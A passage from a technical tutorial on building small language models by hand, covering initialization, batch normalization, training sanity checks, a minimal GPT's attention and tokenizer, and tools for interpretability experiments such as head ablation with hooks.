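The network's input is a list of 27 numbers, with a 1 in the position of the current letter and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this list by a 27 × 27 array of weights picks out one row of the array, so the weights are the table of scores from the first section.

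Both versions arrive at the same model, and the gradient p − y from the previous section explains why. Suppose that "m" appears eight times in the data, followed by "a" six times and by "e" twice. Summed over the eight cases, the gradient for the score of "a" is 8p − 6. It reaches zero only when p is 6/8, the value that counting gives. The loss of this one-layer network has no other low point where training could get stuck.

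The counting model and the network differ on character pairs that never occur in the training data. Counting gives these pairs a probability of 0, so the loss is infinite if one appears in a new name. The network would need a score of minus infinity to match that, so its probability approaches 0 without reaching it. The usual remedy for the counting model is to add one to every count, and penalizing large scores has a similar effect on the network.

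Someone who has just finished micrograd could build this network on their own engine. *Make more (bigram model) implementation with mojograd* describes a version like this. It needs a separate Value object for every number, so training runs in batches.

### A network that reads three letters

Counting stops working as the context gets longer. A table for three letters of context would have 27³ = 19,683 rows and 531,441 entries, but 80% of the names provide only 182,625 examples, or about nine per row. Most rows would be empty or nearly empty.

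Lecture three replaces the table with a multilayer perceptron based on a 2003 design by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. The network looks up an embedding, a list of ten numbers, for each of the three preceding letters and joins them into 30 inputs. A hidden layer of 200 tanh neurons takes these inputs, and an output layer produces 27 scores. Because training adjusts the embeddings too, letters used in similar ways can end up with similar embeddings, and what the network learns about one then helps with the other.

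| Part | Shape | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 27 × 10 | 270 |
| Hidden weights | 30 × 200 | 6,000 |
| Hidden biases | 200 | 200 |
| Output weights | 200 × 27 | 5,400 |
| Output biases | 27 | 27 |
| Total | | 11,897 |

The training run takes 200,000 steps of 32 examples each, with a learning rate of 0.1 for the first half and 0.01 for the second. Ten percent of the names form a validation set, used to measure how well the network does on names it hasn't trained on, and another 10% are kept for a final test.

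### A first loss of 27

Karpathy begins the fourth lecture, *Building makemore Part 3*, by looking at the loss on the first training step, which is 27. Guessing uniformly among the 27 characters would give a loss of ln 27, or about 3.30. The network does far worse because it gives high probability to the wrong characters.

A rough calculation explains the size of the error. Each output score is the sum of 200 products of a hidden value, usually close to 1 or −1, and a random weight with a standard deviation of 1. These sums have a standard deviation of about 13, so the highest of 27 scores is typically about two standard deviations, or 26 points, above the average. Softmax gives nearly all the probability to the highest score, so the loss is roughly the gap between that score and the correct token's.

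Multiplying the output weights by 0.01 and setting the output biases to zero fixes this and lowers the first loss to 3.32. Karpathy avoids setting the weights to exactly zero. That would probably be harmless in this layer, but if every layer started at zero, all the neurons in a layer would compute the same thing, receive the same gradient and stay identical.

Before the repair, the loss plot looked like a hockey stick, with a steep drop followed by a long flat stretch. The loss dropped steeply because training was shrinking the oversized weights, which Karpathy thinks took up the first several thousand steps.

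### Saturated neurons and the scale of the weights

Even with a healthy first loss of 3.32, most of the 200 hidden neurons still output values close to 1 or −1. The sums going into tanh range from about −15 to 15, and tanh is almost flat beyond ±3. Its slope is 1 − t², where t is the neuron's output, so a neuron with an output of 0.99 passes back only 2% of the gradient it receives. A neuron on the flat part for every example in the data gets almost no gradient and stops learning. Karpathy checks for these dead neurons by drawing a grid of 32 examples by 200 neurons, with a white square wherever the output is beyond ±0.99. A dead neuron would show up as a white column. He finds none, though many of the squares are white.

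The sums are too large because each one adds 30 products. If the inputs and weights both have a standard deviation of 1, the sum of n products has a variance of n, and so a standard deviation of √n. Dividing the weights by √n brings the standard deviation back to 1. Karpathy shows this with ten random inputs, where the standard deviation grows to about 3 and returns to 1 after he divides the weights by √10.

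Tanh then squeezes the numbers together, so the weights need a boost to compensate, called the gain. PyTorch's recommended gain for tanh is 5/3, which gives a scale of (5/3)/√30, or about 0.30. This method, Kaiming initialization, takes its name from Kaiming He, whose 2015 paper worked out the equivalent for ReLU. Karpathy says he doesn't know where the 5/3 comes from, only that it works. He also starts by dividing by √10 and then notices that the layer has 30 inputs, an easy mistake because each letter has ten numbers. The starting weights after these repairs are:

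```python
W1 = torch.randn(30, 200) * (5/3) / 30**0.5
b1 = torch.randn(200) * 0.01
W2 = torch.randn(200, 27) * 0.01
b2 = torch.zeros(27)
```

*makemore_BatchNorm*, a learner's rerun of the lecture's code, lists the losses after each change. The last three columns of numbers come from a single run of each version.

| Version | Loss at first step | Final training loss | Final validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
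| Original | 27.88 | 2.124 | 2.165 |
| Output weights × 0.01, output biases zero | 3.32 | 2.070 | 2.131 |
| Hidden weights × 0.2 (chosen by eye) | 3.31 | 2.036 | 2.103 |
| Hidden weights × 0.30 (from the formula) | 3.32 | 2.038 | 2.107 |
| Batch normalization added | 3.31 | 2.067 | 2.105 |

The repairs lowered the validation loss by only about 0.06, which raised the typical probability of the correct letter from 11.5% to 12.2%. Even the original network produced plausible names such as "salayson" and "dearyn", so someone looking only at its output would have had little reason to suspect a fault. The last three validation losses are too close to rank with only one run each.

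Karpathy explains that a network with one hidden layer can still train with weights initialized this badly, but a 50-layer network might not train at all. The rerun partly shows why. In a network with five tanh layers, a gain of 0.5 makes the gradients about 16 times smaller at the first layer than at the last. A gain of 3 makes them about three times larger at the first layer than at the last, and saturates more than 40% of the outputs in every layer. With a gain of 5/3, the gradients at the two layers differ by a factor of only 1.4.

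### Batch normalization

Choosing the scale for every layer by formula gets harder as networks become deeper and more varied. Batch normalization, which a team at Google published in 2015, instead forces the sums into a good range during training, using the mean and standard deviation over the batch as described in the previous section. The sums only need to be in that range at the start, and training may do better by moving them, so the network also learns a gain and a shift for each neuron. These add 400 parameters here. The hidden biases become useless because subtracting the mean cancels them.

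Batch normalization made no clear difference to the validation loss in the table. Karpathy hadn't expected it to, because the weights of this small network were already well scaled. It helps in deeper networks by making the starting scale of the weights matter much less.

A drawback of batch normalisation is that the network's prediction for one name depends on which other names are in the batch. The resulting noise makes it harder for the network to memorise examples, which may be why the last row of the table has a higher training loss but much the same validation loss. The dependence also causes bugs. Karpathy says he has "shot myself in the foot with this layer over and over again", and advises avoiding it where possible.

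A batch normalization layer can't normalize a single example on its own, because one example has no spread to divide by. During training, the layer therefore keeps running averages of the means and standard deviations, which it uses once training is over. Fleuret notes in *Batch normalization* that this saves an extra pass through the data. In the rerun, the running averages gave a validation loss of 2.1051, against 2.1049 for a full pass. A common bug is forgetting to tell the layer that training is over. Predictions then keep changing with the batch, though the loss may still look normal.

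### Checks that carry over to any training run

**Initial loss** should equal the logarithm of the number of tokens if the network is meant to start with no preference among them. This check takes one step and finds overconfident outputs. It doesn't detect problems in earlier layers, such as the saturation in the network with a loss of 3.32. It can also give a false alarm if the programmer has deliberately set the output biases to match letter frequencies.

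To overfit one batch, the learner trains on the same few examples until the network has memorised them, which shows that gradients reach the parameters and that the network can fit something. The first five names in the file, "emma", "olivia", "ava", "isabella" and "sophia", make a convenient batch of 32 examples. The loss shouldn't reach zero on this batch, because all five names start from the same empty context but have different first letters. The best the network can do there is give each of the five letters a probability of 1/5, so the lowest possible average loss is 5 × ln 5 / 32, or about 0.25. A learner who expects zero will waste time looking for a bug. Memorising the batch is little evidence that the labels are correct, because a network of this size can memorise 32 wrong labels just as easily.

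**Activation and gradient histograms** show how the outputs and gradients are distributed in each layer. For tanh layers with a gain of 5/3, Karpathy looks for a standard deviation of around 0.65, about 5% of outputs beyond ±0.97, and gradients of similar size across layers. In the rerun, a healthy network with its tanh layers removed shows 32% "saturation", but the number is meaningless there because a linear layer has no flat part. Batch normalization also makes the activations look good whatever the weights are, so the histograms can hide a badly chosen learning rate.

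The **update-to-weight ratio** of a weight matrix is the standard deviation of its update (the learning rate times the gradient) divided by the standard deviation of its weights. Karpathy aims for roughly 0.001. With a learning rate of 0.1, his network's ratio is about 0.003, which he accepts, while a learning rate of 0.001 makes the updates far too small. When he adds batch normalization and stops scaling the weights by the number of inputs, the histograms still look fine but the ratio falls well below 0.001, so he raises the learning rate tenfold.

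The update-to-weight ratio is useful because a learning rate that suits one network can be useless for another. In Dive into Deep Learning's *Normalization Layers*, a rate of 0.1 that worked for a multilayer perceptron left LeNet, an early image network, guessing at random for several passes through the data, and LeNet needed a rate of 2.0. But a ratio of 0.001 is only a rule of thumb, and the output layer exceeds it at first because its starting weights are so small. With the Adam optimizer, the learner has to measure the actual change in the weights, because that change is no longer the learning rate times the gradient. A good ratio also doesn't show that the weights are moving in a useful direction.

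**Training and validation curves.** The loss on a single batch is too noisy to show a trend. In the rerun with batch normalization, the logged values jump between 1.83 and 2.48 after the first step. Averaged over every 10,000 steps, the batch losses fall clearly, from about 2.16 to 2.10, when the learning rate drops at the halfway point. If the validation loss rises while the training loss falls, the network is memorising. Here the two losses stay close, and Karpathy suspects that the main limit is now the three-letter context. Validation results become too optimistic if the learner uses them to choose between dozens of versions, so the test set is saved for the end.

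A bug can also make the loss curves look excellent. In the code that prepares the examples, swapping two lines puts the letter to predict inside the three-letter window. The initial loss would still be about 3.3, and the histograms could look normal. The training and validation losses would fall together towards zero, since the validation examples contain the answers too. A learner who had worked out the minimum possible loss on the first five names, about 0.25, would catch this early, because the loss on that batch would drop below it.

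## Building a small GPT by hand

The three-letter network from lecture three has separate weights for every position it reads. The 2,000 weights that process the letter just before the prediction aren't used for the same letter one place further back, and each extra letter of context adds another 2,000. A GPT uses the same weights at every position and computes how much each position should read from each earlier one, so a longer context adds very few parameters. In a model as small as Karpathy's microgpt, each extra position adds 16.

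A bug is much easier to find if you add one component at a time and run the program after each. Karpathy splits microgpt into six versions for this reason, starting with a table of letter counts. The fourth version adds position embeddings, one attention head, normalisation and residual connections. The fifth adds more heads and layers, and the sixth adds the Adam optimizer. Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 34b*, built GPT-2 small the same way in JAX, an array library from Google, and trained it on one RTX 3090 graphics card. Before building any of the model, Thomas tested the training script on a trivial model that only had to return its own input. If that test fails, the fault is almost certainly in the script.

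### Shapes from tokens to scores

This table uses microgpt's vocabulary of 27 tokens, width of 16 (the length of the vector at each position), four attention heads and one layer. microgpt processes one token at a time, while a PyTorch version would process a batch, here 32 sequences of 8 tokens.

| Step | Calculation | Shape of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Integers from 0 to 26 | 32 × 8 |
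| Token embeddings | Look up each token in a 27 × 16 table | 32 × 8 × 16 |
| Position embeddings | Add the first 8 rows of a 16 × 16 table | 32 × 8 × 16 |
| Queries, keys and values | Multiply by three 16 × 16 matrices | 32 × 8 × 16 each |
| Split into heads | Cut each vector of 16 into four of 4 | 32 × 4 × 8 × 4 each |
| Attention weights | Compare queries with keys, scale, mask, apply softmax | 32 × 4 × 8 × 8 |
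| Head outputs | Take weighted sums of the values | 32 × 4 × 8 × 4 |
| Joined heads | Put the four pieces together, multiply by a 16 × 16 matrix | 32 × 8 × 16 |
| Feed-forward layer | Widen to 64 numbers, apply ReLU, narrow to 16 | 32 × 8 × 16 |
| Output logits | Multiply by a 16 × 27 matrix | 32 × 8 × 27 |

Attention and the feed-forward layer both take in and return 32 × 8 × 16 arrays, so a programmer can stack as many layers as the computer can handle.

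microgpt's sizes are awkward for catching mistakes. The width and the maximum context are both 16, and there are four heads of size 4, so code that swaps two dimensions may run without an error. While testing, it's safer to pick sizes that all differ, such as three heads of size 8, a width of 24 and sequences of 10 tokens.

Position embeddings encode where each token is in the sequence. *MicroGPT Visualized* notes that without them, an "m" at the start of a name and an "m" three places later get the same vector. A one-layer model would then make the same prediction after "aem" as after "eam", because attention would add up information from the earlier letters regardless of their order.

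### One attention head on three letters

A head multiplies the vector at each position by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The query represents the information a position needs, the key represents the information it contains, and the value is what the head passes on. The numbers below, for the first three letters of "emma", are made up to keep the arithmetic easy. The two m's have different numbers only because their position embeddings differ.

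| Letter | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| e | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 2, 0) |
| first m | (1, 0, 2, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 2) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| second m | (2, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 2, 1) | (0, 2, 0, 1) |

To compute the output for the second "m", the head multiplies the query of the second "m" by each key, number by number, and adds up the products. The scores are 4 for "e", 0 for the first "m" and 2 for the second "m" itself. Dividing by √4, the square root of the head size, gives 2, 0 and 1. Softmax turns these into weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, so about two-thirds of the weight is on "e". The head multiplies the three values by their weights and adds them up to get its output, (0.67, 0.58, 1.33, 0.24).

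| Reading position | Scaled scores for e, m, m | Weights after masking | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| e | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0, 2, 0) |
| first m | 1, 0, 2 | 0.73, 0.27, 0 | (0.73, 0.27, 1.46, 0) |
| second m | 2, 0, 1 | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 | (0.67, 0.58, 1.33, 0.24) |

The row for the first "m" shows why a GPT needs a causal mask. That position's highest score is for the second "m", the letter it has to predict, and without a mask it would take two-thirds of its information from there. The mask replaces every score for a later position with −∞ before the softmax. *Causal masking*, a page from the AI software company Modular, explains that those positions then get a weight of zero. The remaining weights add up to one.

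Setting the weights to zero after the softmax is not equivalent to masking the scores before it, because some information about the answer still gets through. The first "m" would keep weights of 0.24 and 0.09, and both depend on the second "m", because its score contributed to the total that the softmax divided by. The model will learn to use this information during training.

microgpt has no mask. It processes the letters in order and appends each new key and value to a list, so later letters aren't in the list yet. Karpathy notes that programmers usually associate such a store, the KV cache, with generating text. During training, his program also backpropagates through it.

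Dividing the scores, here by √4, matters more in models with larger heads. If the numbers in a query and a key vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the score for a head of size d has a standard deviation of √d. The sums going into tanh in lecture four were too large for the same reason. GPT-2's heads have size 64, so unscaled scores would have a standard deviation of 8. Softmax would then put nearly all the weight on one token, and its gradients would be very small, as Modular's *Multi-head attention* points out. Even in the example, leaving out the division raises the weight on "e" from 0.67 to 0.87.

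### Several heads and the rest of the layer

With four heads, the model can look for four different things at once. Each head returns 4 numbers per position, the program joins them into 16, and a final matrix mixes them. In PyTorch, one matrix can compute the queries, keys and values for all the heads:

```python
class Attention(nn.Module):
    def __init__(self, width=16, heads=4, context=16):
        super().__init__()
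        self.heads = heads
        self.qkv = nn.Linear(width, 3 * width)
        self.out = nn.Linear(width, width)
        self.register_buffer("past", torch.tril(torch.ones(context, context)))

    def forward(self, x):
        B, T, C = x.shape                      # 32, 8, 16
        size = C // self.heads                 # 4
        q, k, v = self.qkv(x).split(C, dim=2)
        q = q.view(B, T, self.heads, size).transpose(1, 2)   # 32 × 4 × 8 × 4
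        k = k.view(B, T, self.heads, size).transpose(1, 2)
        v = v.view(B, T, self.heads, size).transpose(1, 2)
        scores = q @ k.transpose(2, 3) / size**0.5           # 32 × 4 × 8 × 8
        scores = scores.masked_fill(self.past[:T, :T] == 0, float("-inf"))
        mixed = scores.softmax(dim=-1) @ v                   # 32 × 4 × 8 × 4
        return self.out(mixed.transpose(1, 2).reshape(B, T, C))
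```

The feed-forward layer then works on each position separately. It is the multilayer perceptron from lecture three with different sizes. The rest of a transformer layer takes two lines:

```python
x = x + attention(norm1(x))
x = x + feed_forward(norm2(x))
```

The `x +` in each line is a residual connection. It keeps a running vector at every position, called the residual stream, which each part of the model reads from and adds to. Addition copies gradients backward unchanged, as it did in micrograd, so the gradient reaches the early layers both directly and through the matrices in between.

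Layer normalisation keeps the numbers in a workable range. It standardises the values within each position's vector, rather than each neuron's values across a batch as batch normalisation does, so a prediction never depends on the other examples. It turns (4, 2, 2, 0), which has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41, into (1.41, 0, 0, −1.41), and then applies a learned gain and shift. microgpt uses a simpler version, RMSNorm, which only divides by the root of the mean square. For the same vector, this is 2.45, and the result is (1.63, 0.82, 0.82, 0).

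Finally, the output matrix produces 27 logits for each position. The batch therefore contains 32 × 8 = 256 predictions, and the loss is averaged over them. To generate a name, the program uses only the logits at the last position. It turns them into probabilities, samples a token, adds it to the input and runs the model again.

Dividing the logits by a temperature before the softmax controls how random the choice is. microgpt uses 0.5, which doubles every logit and so squares the probabilities before rescaling them to sum to 1. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. This makes the names more plausible but less varied.

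### Counting the parameters

If the parameter count comes out exactly right, the learner has probably not left out a matrix or given one the wrong size.

| Part | microgpt | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | 27 × 16 = 432 | 50,257 × 768 = 38,597,376 |
| Position embeddings | 16 × 16 = 256 | 1,024 × 768 = 786,432 |
| Attention | 4 × 16 × 16 = 1,024 | 12 × (4 × 768 × 768 + 3,072) = 28,348,416 |
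| Feed-forward layers | 2 × 16 × 64 = 2,048 | 12 × (2 × 768 × 3,072 + 3,840) = 56,669,184 |
| Normalisation | 0 | 25 × 2 × 768 = 38,400 |
| Output matrix | 27 × 16 = 432 | 0 (shared) |
| Total | 4,192 | 124,439,808 |

The 3,072 and 3,840 are biases, which microgpt doesn't have. GPT-2 small has two normalisations in each of its 12 layers and one more before the output, 25 in total. It uses the same matrix to look up tokens and to score possible next tokens. A learner who forgets to share this matrix gets 163,037,184 parameters, which is too many by 38,597,376, the size of the matrix.

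The table doesn't include the number of heads. Twelve heads of size 64 need the same number of weights as one head of size 768, so checking the parameter count won't catch a mistake in how the program splits the heads. It also won't catch a missing mask or residual connection, since neither has any parameters.

### What microgpt keeps and drops

In a February 2026 post, Karpathy claims that microgpt contains the full algorithmic content of a GPT. Its 200 lines cover the data, tokenizer, autograd, model, Adam, training and text generation. He lists three simplifications of GPT-2's design: RMSNorm, no biases, and ReLU in place of GELU, a smoother function with a similar shape. The code has a few more. It uses a separate output matrix, normalises the vectors right after the embeddings but not before the output, and omits dropout, which GPT-2 used in training to switch off some of the numbers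 at random.

The largest omission is tensors. microgpt creates a Python object for every number, as micrograd does. Karpathy puts the running time at about a minute for 1,000 steps on his laptop, or 60 milliseconds a step, but the FAQ in the same post contradicts this by saying that a step takes seconds. A commenter on Karpathy's code, chanjoongx, reports a NumPy version with hand-written gradients that takes 0.15 milliseconds a step, about 250 times faster than the original. The same model ran more slowly on a high-end graphics card than in NumPy, because the matrices are so small that starting each calculation takes longer than doing it.

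Microgpt can't replace lecture seven. Someone who follows every line of it will understand what a GPT computes, but they won't have written a mask or split an array into heads, and many of the bugs in a real GPT come from those steps.

Learners who run microgpt needn't worry if their final loss differs from Karpathy's 2.37. In *Learning LLMs Through MicroGPT*, Kartones ran a slightly modified copy with the same 4,192 parameters and finished at 2.65. The program prints the loss for one name at a time, and some names are harder to predict than others. In the first 13 steps of Karpathy's run, the loss varied between 2.80 and 3.42. An average over the last hundred steps would be better for comparison.

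The post also lists how commercial models differ from microgpt. For example, they have far more parameters, train on far more data, represent positions differently, and get further training that turns a model that continues documents into a chatbot. Karpathy thinks none of these differences changes the core algorithm. The tokenizer is one of the first differences a learner will run into.

### Merging letters into tokens

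Lecture eight builds the tokenizer as a separate program with its own training data. Its method, byte-pair encoding, repeatedly finds the most common pair of neighbouring tokens and merges it into a new one. Take a training text that consists of "banana" and "bandana", which is 13 letters:

1. The pair "a" + "n" occurs four times, more than any other, so it becomes the token "an".
2. "b" + "an" and "an" + "a" now occur twice each. Taking the one that appears first gives "ban".
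3. "an" + "a" still occurs twice, so it becomes "ana".

"Banana" is now "ban" + "ana", and "bandana" is "ban" + "d" + "ana", so the 13 letters have become five tokens. Diehl explains in *Transformer Architecture* that the tokenizer encodes a new word by applying the merges in the order it learned them. It first turns "ananas" into "an" + "an" + "a" + "s", and then into "an" + "ana" + "s".

GPT-2's tokenizer starts with the 256 possible bytes, which can represent any text, and adds 50,000 merges and one special token, for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Merges shorten sequences, which saves a lot of computation because attention compares every position with every earlier one.

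Tokenization also helps to explain why chatbots became notorious in 2024 for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". If "banana" is split into "ban" and "ana", the model receives two integers that don't show how many a's the word contains. It has to have learned from other text that "ban" contains one "a" and "ana" contains two. Models can learn this, and writing the word out letter by letter helps them count, because each letter then gets its own token. Karpathy traces many strange behaviours of language models to tokenization and hopes that somebody will find a way to remove it.

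A learner can test a tokenizer by checking that encoding a text and then decoding it gives back the same text. Decoding tokens and then encoding the result doesn't always give back the same tokens. For example, the tokens "b", "a" and "n" decode to "ban", which the tokenizer encodes as a single token.

### Four tests of a finished GPT

Four tests find most of the common faults in a GPT before a long training run. The first three appear in some form in *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019), Karpathy's guide to avoiding silent bugs.

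**The first loss should be close to the logarithm of the vocabulary size.** As in the previous section, checking this catches starting weights that are too large. microgpt starts at 3.37, and GPT-2 should start near ln 50,257, or 10.82. Suppose a learner uses one matrix for both GPT-2's embedding and output layers but leaves it at PyTorch's default scale for embeddings, a standard deviation of 1. Each logit is a sum of 768 products, so the logits have a standard deviation of about 28, and the first loss is well over 100. The check also catches a program that sums the loss over a sequence instead of averaging it, which would give about 16.5 for "emma".

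**Changing a later token should leave all earlier outputs unchanged.** This one catches a missing or faulty mask:

```python
model.eval()                                   # switches dropout off
changed = tokens.clone()
changed[:, 5] = (changed[:, 5] + 1) % 27
gap = (model(tokens) - model(changed)).abs()
assert gap[:, :5].max() < 1e-5                 # earlier positions
assert gap[:, 6:].max() > 1e-5                 # later positions
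```

The last line checks that attention carries any information forward. Lynx Cortex's *causality perturbation*, an exercise from an online course, uses essentially the same test for earlier positions. In Lynx Cortex's *causal mask*, learners also run the test on a deliberately broken model to confirm that the test fails, which is a good habit with any test.

*causal mask* also warns about an off-by-one mistake that stops each position from reading itself. The first position then has nothing to read, and its softmax divides zero by zero. In PyTorch, the result is "not a number", which soon spreads through the calculations, so the learner will notice. But some programs mask with a very large negative number instead of −∞, as *I made a transformer by hand (no training!)* correctly does. Combined with the off-by-one mistake, this can give the first position equal weights on every token, including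 later ones, without any error, though the test above would catch it.

Karpathy's guide suggests using gradients to check that the output at one position doesn't depend on later positions. The learner takes that output as the loss, backpropagates to the embeddings and checks that no later position has a nonzero gradient. The same method can detect code that mixes information between examples in a batch. Networks often still train with this bug because they learn to ignore the other examples. *neural net checklist*, a small code library, has ready-made functions for this kind of check, for checking the initial loss and for testing whether the model can memorise a batch.

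**The model should be able to memorise one batch.** If it can't, gradients or updates probably aren't reaching some of the parameters. The lowest possible loss for the five names in the previous section was about 0.25. A learner testing a GPT on those names needs to know this minimum precisely, because a model whose attention does nothing could still reach about 0.29. Using only the current letter and its position, it could predict each next character as well as a working GPT could, except after the third letter of "ava" and "isabella", which is "a" in both. A batch with many such clashes is a much better test.

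Karpathy's guide recommends turning off everything unnecessary at this stage. *dropout overfit sanity check* (2026) warns against switching dropout off automatically, a habit that lost the paper's author and several AI coding agents a good deal of time. Running the test with and without dropout takes a few minutes and shows whether to switch it off for a particular model.

**With GPT-2's published weights, the model should reproduce GPT-2's outputs.** This is the strictest test of the architecture, but microgpt can't be tested this way because its design differs from GPT-2's. The tutorial *building gpt 2 from scratch mechanistic interpretability view* loads the weights from a reference model and compares next-token predictions on a few prompts, because it's easy to get a transpose, a norm or a bias wrong. Comparing all the logits is better, since a model with a small fault often still predicts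 the same most likely token. If the logits differ, the learner can compare the residual stream after each layer to find where the difference starts.

The published weight files store the attention and feed-forward matrices the other way round from PyTorch's linear layers, so the program has to transpose them when loading them. If it doesn't, most of the matrices cause a shape error, but attention's 768 × 768 output matrix loads without an error and the model produces nonsense.

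The published weights can also reveal a bug that may get past the other three tests. Suppose the sequences are 16 tokens long. In the code above, `view(B, T, heads, size)` followed by a transpose gives each head 4 numbers from every token. Writing `view(B, heads, T, size)` instead produces an array of the same shape, but the first head gets all 16 numbers from each of the first four tokens and nothing from the rest. If the learner then joins the heads correctly, information from later tokens leaks into earlier positions, and the second test fails. If they also leave out the transpose when joining the heads, the two mistakes partly cancel out. No information leaks backward and the model trains, but each token can read only the earlier tokens in its own group of four. Changing token 5 still affects positions 6 and 7, so the second test passes. (With 8 tokens, the groups are pairs, and the last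 line of the test catches the bug.) This is a good example of what the Czech Technical University course slides *cnn debugging* tell students to check for, a bug in one function that compensates for a bug in another.

Some bugs get past all four tests:

- On a long text, a data loader could pair each token with the one two places later. The first loss would be right, and the model could memorise a batch. The generated text would look wrong, though, so it's important to read some.
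- The sampling code could multiply by the temperature instead of dividing by it, or read the logits at the wrong position.
- A broken tokenizer goes unnoticed if the reference model gets the same wrong integers.
- Dropout could stay on after training, because the learner turned it off only for the tests.
- Validation text that also appears in the training data will make the results look better than they are.

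### Karpathy's lecture and the GPT-2 exercises

Lecture seven trains a character model on about a megabyte of Shakespeare. It starts with the table of letter pairs, which lowers the loss from about 4.2 for random guessing to about 2.5, then adds attention and the other components. The main check is whether the loss falls after each addition. This shows what each component is for, but a component with a small bug can still lower the loss.

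The GPT-2 notebook that Nanda and Smith recommend, which accompanies Nanda's video tutorial, tests each piece separately. According to *Transformers from scratch*, by the study group arena-in-12-weeks, participants in ARENA's transformer chapter build GPT-2, verify it with the published weights, then train a separate, smaller model and generate text from it. Neither the notebook nor the chapter has learners build the tokenizer. In *Transformer Lens*, a learner working through one of these tutorials mentions that the part that wasn't "from scratch" was an existing tokenizer they had to import.

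The exercises also name more of the model's internal parts. GPT-2's own code has one 768 × 2,304 matrix per layer for queries, keys and values, which is fast but makes the individual heads harder to see. Interpretability researchers think of it as 36 matrices of 768 × 64, with a query, a key and a value matrix for each of the 12 heads. The weights are the same, but splitting them up lets a learner study what one head does. Transformer Circuits, a site that publishes interpretability research, has exercises in which learners describe a head in terms of these matrices, then set its weights by hand so that it carries out a simple algorithm without training.

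Someone who has only done the lecture may have a model with a small fault they never noticed, while someone who has only filled in the notebook has a correct model but has never had to choose a learning rate or work out why a loss stopped falling. For people who plan to do both, the lecture is the better starting point, because the notebook then tests whether they can write the same components without following Karpathy. *Understand Transformers through Tensor Shapes*, which grew out of one learner's notes on the ARENA chapter, is a useful reference for anyone who gets stuck on the arrays.

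Karpathy's lecture follows *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. The paper's model has two connected networks, an encoder and a decoder, because it was built for translation. Nanda and Smith advise learners to ignore most of what they read about the difference between the two, since GPT-2 has only a decoder.

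## What the skills add to interpretability work

A learner whose GPT reproduces GPT-2's outputs has a correct copy of the model but can't yet explain its behaviour. Interpretability researchers start from a question about a model's behaviour, such as how it continues a repeated phrase. They answer it by reading the numbers inside the network, changing some of them and seeing how the output changes. The table lists what such an experiment needs and where a learner can get it. The entries are judgements based on what each kind of course has people do.

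| What an experiment needs | What supplies it | What the learner still has to pick up |
|---|---|---|
| The residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to | Writing a GPT; explainers tend to play it down | How to split the final vector into each head's contribution |
| Attention patterns, the weights each position gives to earlier ones | Both: an explainer shows patterns, and writing a GPT teaches how to compute them | How to check whether a striking pattern affects the output |
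| Bases and directions, since a concept may correspond to a direction in the vector space and not to any single number | A visual explainer for the picture, and linear algebra exercises for the calculations | Practice with real activations |
| Hooks, functions that read or change numbers while a model runs | Neither | A few hours with a library |
| Activation patching, which copies internal numbers from one run into another | Neither, though writing a GPT helps in interpreting the results | Choosing pairs of prompts |
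| Probes, small models that predict a fact from another model's activations | Neither by that name, but a linear probe is the one-layer network from lecture two | Choosing a baseline |
| Sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express activations using a few active units out of many | Neither | How to use one that somebody else has trained |
| Experimental design | Neither | Most of the skill, through small projects |

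### Opening up a nanoGPT-style model

Karpathy designed nanoGPT to train quickly, and three of his choices make it harder to study. All three appear in the attention code that the documentation site Mintlify reproduces.

First, queries, keys and values share one matrix, as in GPT-2's own code. A learner can split it into separate heads without retraining:

```python
W_Q, W_K, W_V = attn.c_attn.weight.split(768, dim=0)   # 768 × 768 each
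W_Q = W_Q.view(12, 64, 768).transpose(1, 2)            # 12 × 768 × 64
```

Next, the program normally calls PyTorch's fast attention routine, which returns only the weighted sums of the values, so the learner has no array of the pattern to look at. The notes in *Transformer internals* explain that the fast routine avoids keeping the full pattern in the graphics card's main memory. For one sequence of 1,024 tokens, GPT-2 small's 144 heads would produce about 151 million weights, or 600 megabytes. PyTorch's *accelerating large language models* replaces nanoGPT's explicit calculation with the fast routine to save this memory.

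nanoGPT still contains the slower calculation for old versions of PyTorch. To use it, the learner sets `self.flash = False` in the constructor, just before the line that checks it. Changing the setting later causes a crash, because the constructor creates the causal mask only when the fast routine is off.

Finally, the code joins the heads' outputs and multiplies them by a 768 × 768 output matrix, after which nobody can tell which head contributed what. The learner has to save or change them before that happens:

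```python
att = F.softmax(att, dim=-1)
self.pattern = att.detach()        # batch × heads × reading position × position read
y = att @ v                        # batch × heads × positions × 64
if self.off is not None:
    y[:, self.off] = 0             # switches off one head
```

The constructor also needs a line that sets `self.off = None`. To get one head's contribution to the residual stream, the learner multiplies the head's 64 numbers by the transpose of the matching 64 columns of the output layer's weights. The 12 contributions and the output layer's bias add up to what the attention layer adds to the residual stream. With no head switched off, the model should give the same logits as the fast version, apart from rounding.

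Reading the attention weights takes different amounts of work in Karpathy's other programs. microgpt computes them explicitly, one head at a time, as *MicroGPT Visualized* shows. nanochat has a separate query layer, but its code, as shown in Mintlify's *flash attention*, still calls the fast routine.

### What TransformerLens adds

Editing the model's source code for every experiment is slow, and it stops being practical when the learner wants to compare several models. TransformerLens, a widely used Python library for interpretability, gives every important array in a model a name, such as `blocks.5.attn.hook_z` for the head outputs in layer 5. One call runs the model and returns all these arrays. Another takes a hook and runs it when the calculation reaches the named point. The example in TransformerLens' *The Hook System* switches off head 3:

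```python
def zero_out_head_3(activation, hook):
    activation[:, :, 3, :] = 0
    return activation
```

Someone who has written attention will ask which dimension holds the heads. TransformerLens puts positions before heads, and nanoGPT does the reverse. If a learner pasted the same line into the nanoGPT code above, it would run without an error but erase token 3's information in every head.

A hook attached directly to the model also stays there until the learner removes it, so a hook that switches off a head will keep it off in every later run. Calls that attach hooks for a single run avoid this.

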